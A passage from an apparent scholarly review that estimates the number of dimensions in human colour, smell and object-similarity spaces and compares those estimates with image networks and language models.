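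Ekman's stimuli differed mainly in hue. In *Three are Not Enough*, Chang and Carroll (1980) chose 26 painted chips to cover the full range of colours in the Munsell system, which orders surface colours by hue, lightness and saturation. They mounted each of the 325 possible pairs on a grey board and showed them under a daylight lamp. Forty-five people, some with normal colour vision and others with one of four colour-vision deficiencies, rated every pair from 0 (identical) to 9 (maximally dissimilar). Two people repeated the task, bringing the total to 50 sets of ratings.

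Chang and Carroll analysed the ratings with INDSCAL, a form of MDS in which all observers share the same axes but can weight them differently. With three axes, they obtained lightness, red–green and yellow–blue, and the hues formed a slightly distorted circle. But they judged that fully accounting for the data took seven axes, give or take one.

Three of the four additional axes were "folded" versions of the standard ones. The folded lightness axis had light and dark chips at one end and medium chips at the other. Folded red–green roughly separated reds and greens from blues, yellows and greys. Folded yellow–blue separated blues and yellows from reds, greens and greys. The seventh axis separated very brilliant yellows and oranges from all other colours, but Chang and Carroll warned that it might be an artefact.

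Squaring a coordinate produces much the same pattern. If lightness runs from −1 for the darkest chip to 1 for the lightest, its square is 1 at both ends and 0 in the middle. If a is the position on the red–green axis, a² is large for reds and greens and small for blues, yellows and greys. An idealised colour with coordinates a, b and c on the standard axes would therefore have the six coordinates a, b, c, a², b² and c². The full set of such points needs six straight axes, although a, b and c are enough to specify any one of them. At a fixed saturation, a is proportional to cos θ, where θ is the hue angle, so a² contains cos 2θ, the same term that bent the hue loop out of its plane in the earlier example.

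### Curved colours or a curved rating scale

The folded axes could therefore come from a curved three-dimensional set of colours or from the way people use a rating scale. For example, an observer comparing five evenly spaced greys might rate the difference between two greys as 3.4 if they are one step apart, 6.4 for two steps, 8.3 for three and 9 for four, so that each additional step adds less to the rating. Classical MDS places these greys on a half-circle of radius 4.5, which needs two axes. The first orders the greys from dark to light and accounts for 78% of the variance. The second accounts for the other 22% and is a folded lightness axis, contrasting the darkest and lightest greys with the medium one, even though the greys differ only in lightness.

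The greys might lie on a curve, with the observer reporting straight-line distances across it, or on a straight line, with the observer compressing large differences. Both would produce the same ratings, and the intrinsic dimension is 1 in both cases.

The form of MDS can also affect the number of axes. Metric scaling generally assumes a straight-line relation between ratings and distances, whereas nonmetric scaling assumes only that they have the same order (Carroll and Arabie, 1980, *Multidimensional Scaling*). A nonmetric analysis could place the five greys on a single line without error. INDSCAL in its usual form is metric, so it can add axes to fit a curved relation between ratings and distances.

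Noise can also distort the scale. Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, simulated children's colour ratings by adding noise to adults' ratings on a four-point scale. This shifted the averages for pairs near the end of the scale, because errors could go in only one direction. In Chang and Carroll's experiment, errors on pairs that should have been rated 9 could likewise only have lowered the average.

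A bent rating scale can explain six of Chang and Carroll's seven axes without an intrinsic dimension above 3, and they themselves doubted the seventh. But a bend that is the same for everyone may not explain everything. The weights that observers gave to the red–green and folded yellow–blue axes were enough to separate all five types of observer, and Chang and Carroll speculated that some of the folded axes reflected unusual cones. However, someone who sees little difference between red and green might also spread the ratings differently over the remaining colours, which would change the folding. Rescaling the 50 sets of ratings by rank order, and comparing three and seven axes with a prediction test like that of Künstle and colleagues, would help to settle whether the ratings need more than three dimensions.

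### Why large colour differences do not add up

There is independent evidence that people compress large colour differences. Izmailov and Sokolov (1991), in *Spherical Model of Color and Brightness Discrimination*, noted that adding up the just-noticeable differences between two colours does not give the difference people report directly. In the spherical model Izmailov describes, colours lie on the surface of a sphere in four-dimensional space. Three angles, corresponding to hue, saturation and brightness, specify each colour, so the intrinsic dimension is 3 and the linear dimension is 4. The perceived difference between two colours is the length of the straight line between them through the sphere, which is shorter than the path along its surface. A reanalysis of earlier judgements of Munsell colours led to the same model.

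Bujack, Teti and colleagues (2022), in *The non-Riemannian nature of perceptual color space*, tested the additivity of colour differences more directly. For over a century, researchers had treated colour space as Riemannian, meaning that it may curve smoothly but the distance between two colours is the length of the shortest path between them. If B lies on the shortest path from A to C, then

distance(A, C) = distance(A, B) + distance(B, C).

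Participants saw three greys at a time and judged which of two was more similar to the third, the reference. Bujack, Teti and colleagues compared two models of these judgements, one that required distances to add up and one that allowed a function to stretch or compress them. The second model predicted held-out judgements substantially better, and its fitted function was compressive, meaning that people judged a large difference to be smaller than the sum of the small differences along the way. This effect is known as diminishing returns.

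Brainard considers the test compelling but raises two concerns. The argument assumes that the shortest path between two greys passes only through greys, which is plausible but was not established by the experiment. The analysis also pooled answers from many online participants, and a pattern in the pooled data may not hold for each person.

In 2025, Stark, Turton and Bujack extended the test to two lines of constant lightness, one from green to pink and the other from blue to orange, in *Diminishing Returns in Perceptual Color Space*. They chose these lines because earlier hue data and two standard formulas for colour difference all indicated that the lines were probably shortest paths. Each of 755 participants judged 60 sets of three colours. Stark and colleagues found diminishing returns on both lines, but the effect was stronger on one than on the other. A compression function learned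 from one line predicted answers less well on the other. This is evidence against colour space being a perfect sphere, because a sphere curves equally everywhere and so implies the same compression along every shortest path.

These results concern the distances between colours, and colours still vary in three independent ways. *The Geometry of Color in the Light of a Non-Riemannian Space* (Bujack, Stark and colleagues, 2025) still describes colours by hue, saturation and lightness, and derives all three from judged similarity. The linear dimension may be higher than three, because compressed distances do not fit in a flat three-dimensional space, and an analysis that uses straight axes needs more of them to represent those distances.

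The results are also a problem for Rosenthal's proposal that the number of JNDs between two stimuli measures how much the corresponding qualities differ. People's judgements of large differences are not additive, as JND counts are by definition. Rosenthal could reply that such judgements rely on introspection, which he distrusts. In that case, JND counts and difference judgements would measure different distances over the same three-dimensional set of colours.

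Judged similarity also depends on instructions. Ennis and Zaidi asked four observers to find the midpoint between two colours. In flat geometry, lines joining the midpoints of opposite sides of a four-sided figure cross at their own midpoints, so two sequences of midpoint settings should lead to the same central colour. When observers looked for the colour most similar to both endpoints, the two results were clearly different in all but one case. When they looked for the colour halfway between the endpoints in both redness–greenness and blueness–yellowness, the results coincided. A plain dissimilarity rating, like Chang and Carroll's, leaves each observer to decide what to compare.

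### Colours seen against a surround

All of these experiments used a neutral or otherwise controlled background. When the background varies, the intrinsic dimension can exceed three, because the appearance of a patch then also depends on light from outside it.

*Brightness and Darkness as Perceptual Dimensions* (Vladusich, Lucassen and Cornelissen, 2007) reports a study of how people perceive greys. In one display, a grey ring surrounded a black disc on a white background. Contrast with the disc makes the ring look brighter, and contrast with the background makes it look darker. If the visual system subtracted one effect from the other, every grey would lie on a single line from dark to bright, and an observer could always match the ring by adjusting the luminance of a second ring.

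Now suppose the second ring lies between a dark-grey disc and a light-grey background. Making this ring lighter increases its contrast with the disc but reduces its contrast with the background. If brightness and darkness are separate dimensions, the observer can match either the brightness or the darkness of the first ring but not both, so a perfect match should be impossible.

Six observers made the best match they could and rated from 1 to 10 how possible a perfect match was. Their ratings fell as the difference in contrast between the displays grew. A model with separate brightness and darkness dimensions explained more than 96% of the variance in the luminance settings, and the same fitted weights then predicted the ratings well. However, low-contrast rings looked foggy, which might itself have prevented a match. In a second experiment, Vladusich and colleagues kept overall contrast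 constant, swapped the light and dark regions, and had six observers rate the similarity of rings shown one after the other. The model predicted the general pattern, but in one condition it implied an almost perfect match where observers still saw a difference. Vladusich and colleagues suggest the model may have left out an adjustment for contrast, or that greys may have a third dimension.

The two dimensions of grey that Vladusich and colleagues describe vary independently, so they add to the intrinsic dimension. Within any single display, though, changing the ring's luminance moves its grey along a line, as expected from matching. The second dimension appears only in comparisons between displays with different surroundings. Other researchers have proposed that the two dimensions are the reflectance of a surface and the strength of the light falling on it. Vladusich and colleagues object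 that a flat computer display gives observers little basis for separating the two.

To get from two dimensions to six, Vladusich and colleagues propose that redness and greenness are also separate dimensions, as are blueness and yellowness. They reinterpreted matches collected by Vebjørn Ekroll and colleagues instead of running their own colour experiment. Observers in that study adjusted a disc on a red background to match one on a grey background. They could match a green disc, or a disc redder than the red background, but not a red disc less saturated than that background. Vladusich and colleagues argue that the red background adds greenness to the adjustable disc without cancelling its redness, whereas the disc on grey has redness alone. This would explain the failed match, but the failure shows only that three dimensions are too few, not that there are six.

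Mausfeld's *Colour within an internalist framework* reports another test, published by Ekroll and colleagues in 2002. It compared two ways of finding the colourless point for a patch on a coloured surround. One is to find the light that makes the patch look grey. The other is to find lines of lights that share a hue and see where they converge. Three-dimensional models of colour coding imply that both methods give the same point, but Ekroll and colleagues found that they give different points.

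Reinhard Niederée's chapter *More than three dimensions* (2010) argues from continuity. Mausfeld describes its result as a rigorous proof that, under assumptions behind almost all models of colour coding, a patch and its surround require more than three dimensions. All the colours that patches can have on one surround can be pictured as a solid block. By continuity, a slight change of surround should shift the block only slightly. In three dimensions, the shifted block still overlaps most of the original, so most patches have an exact match on the new surround. In four dimensions, the whole block can move slightly along the fourth axis, leaving no patch with an exact match. If matches fail across the interior of the block even for tiny changes of surround, three dimensions cannot be enough.

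Similarity data also suggest an additional dimension. Bimler, Paramei and Izmailov (2009) found that colours darkened by a bright surround required four dimensions, two of them achromatic. This is a count of linear dimensions, so curvature might account for part of it, though curvature would not explain the failures to match.

Mausfeld concludes that it is a mistake to treat colour as an attribute with a fixed number of dimensions, independent of the object that appears to have it. A narrower conclusion is enough to reconcile the experiments, namely that isolated patches on a fixed background have three intrinsic dimensions and patches on varying backgrounds have more, though it is not clear how many. Clark already allows for this by claiming three dimensions only for isolated samples.

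### People with two or four kinds of cone

Dichromats have two types of cone instead of three. Protanopes lack the long-wavelength cone and deuteranopes lack the medium-wavelength one. They can match any light with two primaries, so for them isolated patches have an intrinsic dimension of at most 2. Maxwell used the lights that dichromats confuse to work out the sensitivities of the three normal cones. Chang and Carroll's seven-axis space describes a group that included both kinds of dichromat, whose colours vary in only two independent ways. *Multidimensional Scaling of Large Chromatic Differences by Normal and Color-Deficient Subjects* reports a space with only three axes (red–green, blue–yellow and white–black), based on data from 15 people with normal colour vision, two protanopes and two deuteranopes.

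People with anomalous trichromacy have three kinds of cone, but one has an altered sensitivity. The colour matches they accept differ from most people's, but they still need three primaries.

Some women have a fourth kind of cone. The genes for the long- and medium-wavelength pigments are on the X chromosome. Women have two X chromosomes, and each cone cell uses only one, so a woman who carries the gene for an altered pigment can have cones with that pigment as well as the three normal kinds. In 2010, Gabriele Jordan and colleagues tested whether such carriers, whom they estimated to be about 12% of women, could distinguish lights that look identical to people with three kinds of cone. Of 24 women who were certain to carry the gene for deuteranomaly, a mild red–green deficiency, only one behaved on every test as if she had four-dimensional colour vision. For a fourth kind of cone to add a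 fourth dimension, later stages of vision must keep its signal separate from the others. An ordinary screen cannot be used to find such people, because it mixes only three primaries.

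## Human smell: a quality space whose dimension is disputed

Three kinds of cone limit the colours of isolated patches to three dimensions, and matching experiments show that people with normal colour vision use all three. People have about 400 types of odour receptor, but estimates of the dimension of smell based on what people report or can tell apart mostly lie between two and twenty. Meister pointed out in *On the dimensionality of odor space* (2015) that nobody had done the kind of mixing experiments for smell that settled the number for colour.

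### Why counting receptors is not enough

Two odours can smell different only if they activate the receptors differently. If smell varies smoothly with receptor activity, its intrinsic dimension is at most about 400, the number of receptor types in humans. It could be far lower, because later stages of the nervous system may merge the signals.

Meister's example of such merging is the bacterium *E. coli*, which has five kinds of chemical receptor. All five act on the concentration of one signalling molecule, and that concentration controls how the bacterium moves. The five receptor types therefore produce a single dimension, from attraction to repulsion. The bacterium still needs all five because one protein can't easily bind many different molecules tightly. Similarly, odour molecules are scarce in the mucus that lines the human nose, so a receptor must bind them tightly, which makes it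 selective for molecules of a particular shape. People might need hundreds of receptor types just to detect the molecules that matter, whether or not they can distinguish every pattern of receptor activity.

Young, Keller and Rosenthal (2014) point out in *Quality-space theory in olfaction* that several types of receptor contribute to the human sense of temperature, but its quality space seems to have one dimension, from cold to hot. They even call the match between three cone types and three colour dimensions a coincidence. That goes too far, because three cone types allow at most three dimensions, but they are right that a receptor count cannot show how many of the possible dimensions people use.

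### A smell space built from small steps

Young and colleagues apply Rosenthal's quality-space theory to smell. The theory requires just-noticeable differences, which single molecules do not provide because people can usually smell the difference when even one atom is added, removed or replaced. Mixtures avoid this problem because an experimenter can change the ratio of two ingredients as gradually as needed. Mixtures are also what people normally smell, and the scent of a rose contains 275 different odorous molecules. Young and colleagues knew of no attempt to build a smell space from mixtures in this way, which they attributed to the enormous amount of data required.

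They nevertheless estimate its dimension. The smell of a mixture usually falls between those of its ingredients, so two molecules and their mixtures fill a line. Four molecules fill a square and eight fill a cube, with one molecule at each corner. Each doubling of the number of molecules adds a dimension, so 1,000 molecules give about 10 dimensions and 100,000 give about 17.

These figures depend on placing the molecules at the corners of a cube. A flat polygon can also have 1,000 corners and contain all their mixtures, yet it has only two dimensions. But the proportions of 1,000 ingredients can vary in 999 independent ways, so if every mixture smelled different, the space would need at least 999 dimensions, more than the receptors allow. Some mixtures must therefore smell the same, and the dimension depends on which ones do. This happens even in the square, where an equal mixture of two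 opposite corners lies at the same central point as an equal mixture of the other two.

In 2014, Young and colleagues knew of no two different mixtures that people could not tell apart. But they cited work by Tali Weiss and colleagues showing that mixtures of many randomly chosen molecules come to smell alike, an effect called "olfactory white". Meister takes this convergence, which appears with more than about 20 ingredients, as a sign that smell has around 20 dimensions or fewer. Researchers have since predicted olfactory metamers, physically different mixtures that smell the same. According to *The primacy model and the structure of olfactory space*, the model they used describes each odorant with about 20 parameters.

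### A trillion smells, or ten

Bushdid, Magnasco and colleagues (2014), in *Humans can Discriminate more than one Trillion Olfactory Stimuli*, tried to count the smells people can distinguish. Their calculation assumed a dimension, and such a count cannot determine the dimension by itself, because a trillion smells could come from 100 steps along each of six axes or 10 steps along each of twelve.

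Twenty-six people tried to distinguish 260 pairs of mixtures. Each mixture contained 10, 20 or 30 ingredients from a collection of 128 molecules. In each test, a participant sniffed three vials, two of them containing the same mixture, and picked the odd one out. Mixtures were easier to tell apart when they shared fewer ingredients, and a line fitted to the results indicated that most people could distinguish mixtures that overlapped by less than about 51%.

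Bushdid and colleagues then treated the problem as one of packing balls into a space. There are 1.54 × 10²⁹ ways to choose 30 ingredients from 128. Around a given mixture, they imagined a ball containing all the mixtures within half the distance needed to tell two apart. Each ball holds about 9 × 10¹⁶ mixtures. Dividing the total number of mixtures by this gives about 1.7 trillion, which they presented as a lower limit.

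Meister objects that the experiment shows only that neighbouring balls tend to smell different, while the calculation requires all of them to smell different from one another. Three colours are enough to paint any number of pennies packed on a desk so that no two touching pennies match, and a few smells could likewise recur throughout the space of mixtures. The calculation rules this out by treating the 128 molecules as 128 independent directions in which smell can vary, which is already an assumption about the dimension of smell.

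Meister then applied the method to simulated senses with known abilities. For an imaginary microbe with only three responses to odours, the method gave an estimate of about 900 billion distinguishable odours. For a model of human colour vision built to distinguish a million colours, the estimate was more than 10²⁷. A third model placed every smell on a circle, which has an intrinsic dimension of 1, and could distinguish only ten smells. It fitted the human data well with one adjustable setting, the amount of noise. The human data are therefore compatible with any number of distinguishable smells from ten to a trillion.

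Gerkin and Castro (2015), in *The number of olfactory stimuli that humans can discriminate is still unknown*, also found statistical faults. Bushdid and colleagues had counted a result as successful discrimination if it was significantly better than guessing. Larger experiments make smaller effects significant, so the estimate grows with the amount of data even if people's ability to tell smells apart stays the same. The original experiment used 20 pairs for each type of comparison. With 5 pairs, the same analysis would have given about 4,600 smells, and with 185, all 1.54 × 10²⁹ possible mixtures. The formula also yields an upper limit instead of a lower one. It would return about 4,500 even for someone who could not tell any of the mixtures apart. The correct lower limit, using the original overlap threshold, is around 10,000.

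Both replies recommend working out the structure of perceived smell first. Meister suggests starting from a mixture of N odours at half strength and measuring how far one must change it, in many directions, before people notice. Write x for the list of changes in the N ingredients. For small changes, discriminability should be roughly

d = xᵀSx,

where S is a symmetric table of sensitivities with N(N + 1)/2 unknown entries. For 20 odours that means measurements in 210 directions. If S had only a few large eigenvalues, only a few directions would matter to the nose. This would estimate the intrinsic dimension from small steps, much as Rosenthal's theory requires, although only around one mixture.

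### Two and ten dimensions from the same table

Other estimates rely on words. For an atlas published in 1985, Andrew Dravnieks had about 150 people judge how well 146 descriptors, such as "fruity" and "sickening", fitted each of 144 single-molecule odorants. An odorant's profile lists the percentage of people who found each word suitable, so it is a point with 146 coordinates.

Koulakov, Kolterman and colleagues (2011), in *In search of the structure of human olfactory space*, fitted a curved surface to these points. Each profile y depended on D numbers x₁ to x_D through a quadratic formula,

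y = a + Σ bᵢxᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ,

where a, bᵢ and cᵢⱼ are lists of 146 constants shared by all the odorants. To guard against overfitting, they left out each odorant in turn, fitted the surface to the rest and measured how close the missing odorant lay to it. With D = 2, the surface accounted for 51% of the variance. One of its two coordinates corresponds to pleasantness. The other is correlated with the polarity of the molecules, which affects how readily they mix with water.

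The surface's intrinsic dimension is 2. Koulakov and colleagues write that it "buckles into all 146 dimensions", meaning that every rating can change along it. But the formula gives it at most five straight axes, one each for x₁, x₂, x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂. Its linear dimension is therefore between 2 and 5, and it can exceed 2 for the same reason that squared coordinates added axes to Chang and Carroll's colour space.

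However, the data don't single out two as the right number, because the number needed depends on how much of the variance one wants to explain. Two dimensions are enough for half of it, while surfaces of up to ten dimensions accounted for 81%. Chance differences between panels of this size would explain about 7%, which leaves 12% for everything else. *Grounding olfactory perception in language* (Mascart, Tran and colleagues, 2026), which Koulakov co-wrote, put the dimension of such profiles at about six.

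Castro, Ramanathan and Chennubhotla (2013), in *Categorical Dimensions of Human Odor Descriptor Space Revealed by Non-Negative Matrix Factorization*, found ten dimensions in the same atlas. Their method rebuilds each odorant's profile by adding together a few basic profiles, using no negative numbers. Each axis therefore runs from the absence of a quality to its presence, and opposite qualities need separate axes. Suppose odours varied only from sickening to fragrant, so that their intrinsic dimension was 1. PCA could represent them on one axis with zero in the middle, but the non-negative method would use one axis for sickening and another for fragrant.

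To choose the number of axes, Castro and colleagues compared the real table with a randomly scrambled one. Beyond ten, an extra axis improved the fit to the real data no more than an extra PCA axis improved the fit to the scrambled data. Ordinary PCA of the real table gave the same cutoff, so the requirement that values be non-negative does not by itself explain why they found ten. Ten is a linear dimension chosen with this stopping rule, and they acknowledge that no single exact criterion exists. A second test, which measured how consistently repeated runs grouped the odours, did not identify a single best number.

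The two analyses also disagree about the shape of smell space. Koulakov and colleagues describe a continuous surface. Castro and colleagues found that most odours had one dominant axis and fell into clusters, with labels such as "woody" and "minty".

Both are limited by the atlas. Its 144 points cannot sample ten dimensions well. It also describes odours in words, and two odours can fit the same descriptions but still be easy to tell apart, so a space of descriptions could have fewer dimensions than a space built from just-noticeable differences.

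### Three dimensions in a hyperbolic space

Yuansheng Zhou, Brian Smith and Tatyana Sharpee proposed in 2018 that odour space is hyperbolic. In flat space the circumference of a circle is proportional to its radius, while in hyperbolic space it grows roughly exponentially with the radius. Hyperbolic space therefore suits anything that branches like a tree, because the number of branches can also grow exponentially. A tree that splits in two at every level has 1,024 tips after ten levels. *Hyperbolic odorant mixtures as a basis for more efficient signaling* points out that the metabolic networks that produce natural odours branch in this way.

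One way to picture the space is as a ball of radius 1 in which the distance between points z and z′ is

arccosh(1 + 2‖z − z′‖² / [(1 − ‖z‖²)(1 − ‖z′‖²)]).

The two factors in the denominator shrink towards zero near the edge, so the same gap in the picture represents a much larger distance there. A gap of 0.1 is a distance of about 0.2 at the centre, but about 1.8 between two points that are both 0.95 from the centre. A hyperbolic map can therefore keep many points well apart in a few dimensions, while a flat map of the same distances might need more.

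The choice of distances matters as much as the geometry. According to Scientific American, Zhou, Smith and Sharpee placed molecules close together if they often occurred together in natural scents. Those distances describe the sources of odours, and people might organise the same odours differently. In *Modeling the Hierarchy of the Human Olfactory Perceptual Space via Hyperbolic Embeddings*, Medbouhi, Taleb and colleagues (2025) say that the 2018 study also showed that hyperbolic space fits human perception better than flat space does, but that it considered only three or more dimensions.

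Medbouhi and colleagues used two dimensions to represent three people's ratings of 160 odorants on 15 descriptors, and concluded that two are enough to capture the key relationships. But they fixed the number in advance and did not report how much a third dimension would improve the fit.

### A network trained to label odours

Lee, Mayhew and colleagues (2022), in *A Principal Odor Map Unifies Diverse Tasks in Human Olfactory Perception*, trained a graph neural network on about 5,000 molecules from two fragrance databases, far more than any of these panels smelled. The molecules had 138 possible labels, such as "creamy" and "grassy". The network treats a molecule as a set of atoms joined by bonds. It updates each atom's description using those of its neighbours, then combines the results into one list of numbers for the whole molecule. The last layer predicts the labels, and the 256-unit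 layer before it is the "principal odor map".

Lee and colleagues tested the network on 400 molecules that were not in its training data. At least 15 trained panellists rated the smell of each molecule on 55 descriptors. After removing weak, contaminated and otherwise unsuitable samples, Lee and colleagues compared the network's predictions with the panel's average ratings for the remaining 320. The network's predictions were closer to that average than the median panellist's ratings were for 53% of the molecules. For an older type of model trained on the same data, the figure was 41%.

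The map also captures similarities in smell that chemical structure alone would miss. Lee and colleagues used the network to find 41 sets of three molecules in which it predicted that two molecules with dissimilar structures would smell more alike than two with similar structures. The panellists' ratings generally agreed with these predictions. Across the training molecules, distances in the map had a correlation of 0.73 with distances based on the odour labels, compared with −0.12 for a standard chemical description.

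The figure of 256 is only the layer's nominal width, so it doesn't make smell 256-dimensional. Mascart and colleagues provide some evidence about the linear dimension, using OpenPOM, a public version of the network that *GraphNOSE* (2026) describes as trained on 4,983 molecules. They compared it with DeepNose, another network that predicts smell from molecular structure, by looking for pairs of directions, one in each network, along which the molecules' positions are correlated. The squared correlations of these pairs added up to about 21.

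Mascart and colleagues interpret this as about 21 shared dimensions. The same total could come from 21 perfectly matched pairs of directions or from 42 pairs with correlations of about 0.71, and a direction with hardly any variance counts as much as one with a lot. Some of the shared directions might also reflect chemistry that people cannot smell, since both networks start from molecular structure. A comparison between OpenPOM and a language model fine-tuned on written odour descriptions avoids that problem and gave a total of about 15. Both totals count straight axes, so they do not conflict with an intrinsic dimension of six or even two. Estimating the map's intrinsic dimension would require applying a method such as TwoNN to the activation vectors.

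Even that number might not be the dimension of human smell. *Metabolic activity organizes olfactory representations* tested a map of this kind on 16 datasets from nine species, including mosquitoes, fruit flies and mice. The map predicted the responses of receptors, neurons and whole animals better than generic chemical descriptions did. Some of its directions may therefore reflect differences that affect how a mosquito responds to an odor but not how the odor smells to a person.

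## Everyday objects: the same similarity task given to people and to models

Estimates for colour, smell and networks are hard to compare because they come from different methods. But for photographs of everyday objects, researchers have used the same triplet task and the same way of counting dimensions for both people and networks. In one such comparison, they found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for an image classifier, but the two sets of dimensions were quite different.

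### Picking the odd one out

The photographs come from THINGS, a database of 1,854 kinds of object. In *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) showed online workers three unlabelled photographs at a time, each of a different kind of object, and asked which was least similar to the other two. Rejecting one object means choosing the other two as the most similar pair.

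The third object sets the context for comparing the other two. People might pair a tomato with milk when the third object is a table, because tomatoes and milk are both food, but perhaps not when it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks. When a tomato is shown with lipstick and a rock, people could pair it with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because both can be thrown. Random triplets therefore sample many of the ways objects can be alike.

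Zheng and colleagues had answers to 1.45 million of the about 1.06 billion possible triplets, or about 0.14%. Such a small sample is enough only if relatively few dimensions explain most of the choices.

### From choices to dimensions

Their model is called SPoSE, for "sparse positive similarity embedding". It describes each object i by a list of numbers xᵢ₁, xᵢ₂ and so on, none of them negative. Each number represents how strongly the object has some property, such as being food or being red. The similarity of objects i and j is

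Sᵢⱼ = Σ xᵢf xⱼf,

where the sum runs over all dimensions f. Two objects are similar if they have high values on the same dimensions. For a triplet i, j and k, the probability that someone chooses i and j as the most similar pair is

P(i, j) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)].

Suppose a tomato has the value 1.5 for food and 1 for red, milk has 1.5 for food only, and lipstick has 1 for red only. The similarity is 2.25 for tomato and milk, 1 for tomato and lipstick, and 0 for milk and lipstick. According to the formula, people should reject the lipstick about 72% of the time, the milk about 21% of the time, and the tomato the rest of the time.

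The researchers don't choose the properties in advance. A computer searches for the non-negative numbers that minimise

−Σ log P(chosen pair) + λ Σ xᵢf.

The first sum is over all the choices and is large if the model assigns low probability to the choices people made. The second adds up every number for every object, and λ sets how heavily this total is penalized. Zheng and colleagues set λ to 0.008, the value at which the model best predicted choices they had left out of the fitting.

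This penalty reduces the number of dimensions by merging similar ones. If two dimensions are identical, with value a for object i and b for object j, together they add 2ab to the similarity of i and j. A single dimension with values √2·a and √2·b adds the same amount, but object i's share of the penalty falls from 2a to about 1.41a. Merging therefore cuts the penalty on these dimensions by 29% without changing the predictions. If the two dimensions differ slightly, merging makes the predictions a little worse, and the model merges them only when the reduction in the penalty is larger than that loss. A penalty on the squared values would not favor merging, because a² + a² equals (√2·a)².

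Zheng and colleagues started with 90 dimensions. After fitting, many had shrunk almost to zero, so they discarded those with an average value below 0.02, which left 49. Eleven more runs from different random starting points produced 47 to 50 dimensions. On average, about 39 of the dimensions in one run had a close match in another.

### From 49 dimensions to 66

Martin Hebart and colleagues published the 49 dimensions in a fuller study in 2020, based on about 1.46 million choices. In *How the mind sees the world*, a commentary on that study, Riesenhuber (2020) reports that around 5,000 people took part and that other people labelled most of the dimensions easily and consistently, for example as "food-related" or "red".

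In Zheng and colleagues' test, the model correctly predicted 63.7% of choices on new triplets, compared with 33.3% for guessing. People often disagree about which object is the odd one out, so even a perfect model that gave one answer per triplet could reach only about 67.3%. The model's gain over guessing was therefore about 89% of the maximum possible gain. Lists of 300 numbers per object, derived from written text, predicted only 49% of choices.

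Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*, extended the experiment to 4.70 million choices by 12,340 people. With the earlier data, the number of dimensions had kept rising as the researchers included more choices. They extrapolated that it would reach about 66.5 with 4.5 to 5 million choices and level off near 67.5. The new fit produced 66 dimensions. Some of the new ones came from splitting old ones, as when green separated from plants. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists names for the dimensions, including "animal-related", "textile", "valuable or precious", "tubular" and "weapon-related or danger-related".

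The 17 extra dimensions did not improve predictions for random triplets. Accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 64.6% for the earlier model, and the ceiling was about 68% for both. But in seven of eight other datasets, the larger model was better at predicting similarities within categories such as animals or vehicles. Whether the extra dimensions should be counted therefore depends on how fine the distinctions need to be. The prediction test of Künstle and colleagues might have indicated far fewer than 66 dimensions.

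Both totals count straight axes, so they are linear dimensions. Excluding negative numbers can also make the totals larger, as it could for the odour axes of Castro and colleagues. The 66 include separate axes for white, black, red, orange and green, even though white and black are opposite ends of lightness. Colour alone takes up at least five of these axes, so the total of 66 is not directly comparable with the usual figure of three dimensions for colour.

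Each object uses only some of the axes. In the 49-dimensional model, objects had non-zero values on a median of 14 dimensions, and Riesenhuber reports that 6 to 11 dimensions per object were enough for 95–99% of the model's performance. The intrinsic dimension around any one object could be well below the total, although these figures do not measure it. Riesenhuber relates the figures to sparse coding in the brain. However, the penalty itself favours sparse solutions, so a good sparse fit is not strong evidence that a person or a network has the kind of sparse code described by HOT-4.

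The model also combines the choices of thousands of people. In the 2023 dataset, the estimated ceiling was about 86% when the same person saw a triplet again 16 to 20 triplets later, compared with 68% for different people. Memory of the first answer may have raised the 86% figure, but much of the disagreement between people probably reflects lasting individual differences. As with other pooled estimates, any one person may use fewer than 66 dimensions.

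### The same task for an image classifier

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner and colleagues (2024) simulated the task with VGG-16, the image classifier that Ansuini and colleagues had also studied. For each triplet, they compared the network's activation vectors for the three images, found the most similar pair and counted the remaining image as the odd one out. They then applied the same fitting method to the network's choices and to people's.

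The similarity judgments yielded 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. Visual properties dominated the network's dimensions, while more of the human dimensions were semantic, concerning what kind of thing an object is or what people use it for. The correlation between the two sets of similarities was 0.55, so similarities in one space account for only about 30% of the variance in the other. Forty of the network's dimensions were enough to account for 95% of the variance in the comparison, which is another reason not to put much weight on the exact total of 70.

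The 70 axes are the ones needed to reproduce choices between images under a rule that favours few, non-negative dimensions. Ansuini and colleagues used other photographs and other measures to obtain their estimates of about 18 and about 200 for VGG-16, so the figures do not conflict.

By 2020, researchers knew that image networks could predict human similarity judgements after some adjustment. That year, in *Extracting low-dimensional psychological representations from convolutional neural networks*, Jha, Peterson and Griffiths compressed the networks' representations into a low-dimensional space and found that it still predicted the judgements. Their method finds how many of a network's dimensions are useful for predicting human judgements and discards any others, so it could make a network look more like a person than it is. Fitting the network's own choices, as Mahner and colleagues did,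 can reveal dimensions that people lack.

### Language models and people who see only words

Du and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the odd-one-out task to two language models. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), these were ChatGPT-3.5, which works with text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which can also process images. Both have since been superseded. The sparse non-negative method gave 66 dimensions for each model, the same number as for people. Many dimensions were easy to interpret, such as "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern". The models' spaces were strongly aligned with the human one and with activity in brain areas that respond selectively to faces and places.

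*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used a language model's representations to predict people's choices about the THINGS photographs. The predictions stayed below the human ceiling, and the representations diverged from human judgements on dimensions grounded in vision. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words and similarly found that the models matched the ratings less well on features tied to the senses or movement than on other features.

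People produce a similar pattern when they judge words, so the pattern in text-only models may not be because they have never seen anything. In *Comparing the Multidimensional Mental Representations of Object Images and Object Nouns*, Stoinski, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) collected 1.3 million odd-one-out choices about 1,388 object names. They found 50 dimensions, including a few for shape but none for colour or texture. The participants presumably knew that tomatoes are red, but their choices did not depend on colour enough for it to appear as a dimension. A missing dimension therefore shows that a property had little effect on the choices in that task, but the person or model may still represent it.

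### What equal counts show

People's similarity judgments had 50 dimensions when they judged names and 49 when they judged pictures, but colour and texture mattered only for the pictures. So even two sets of human judgments can have nearly the same number of dimensions and differ in what those dimensions represent.
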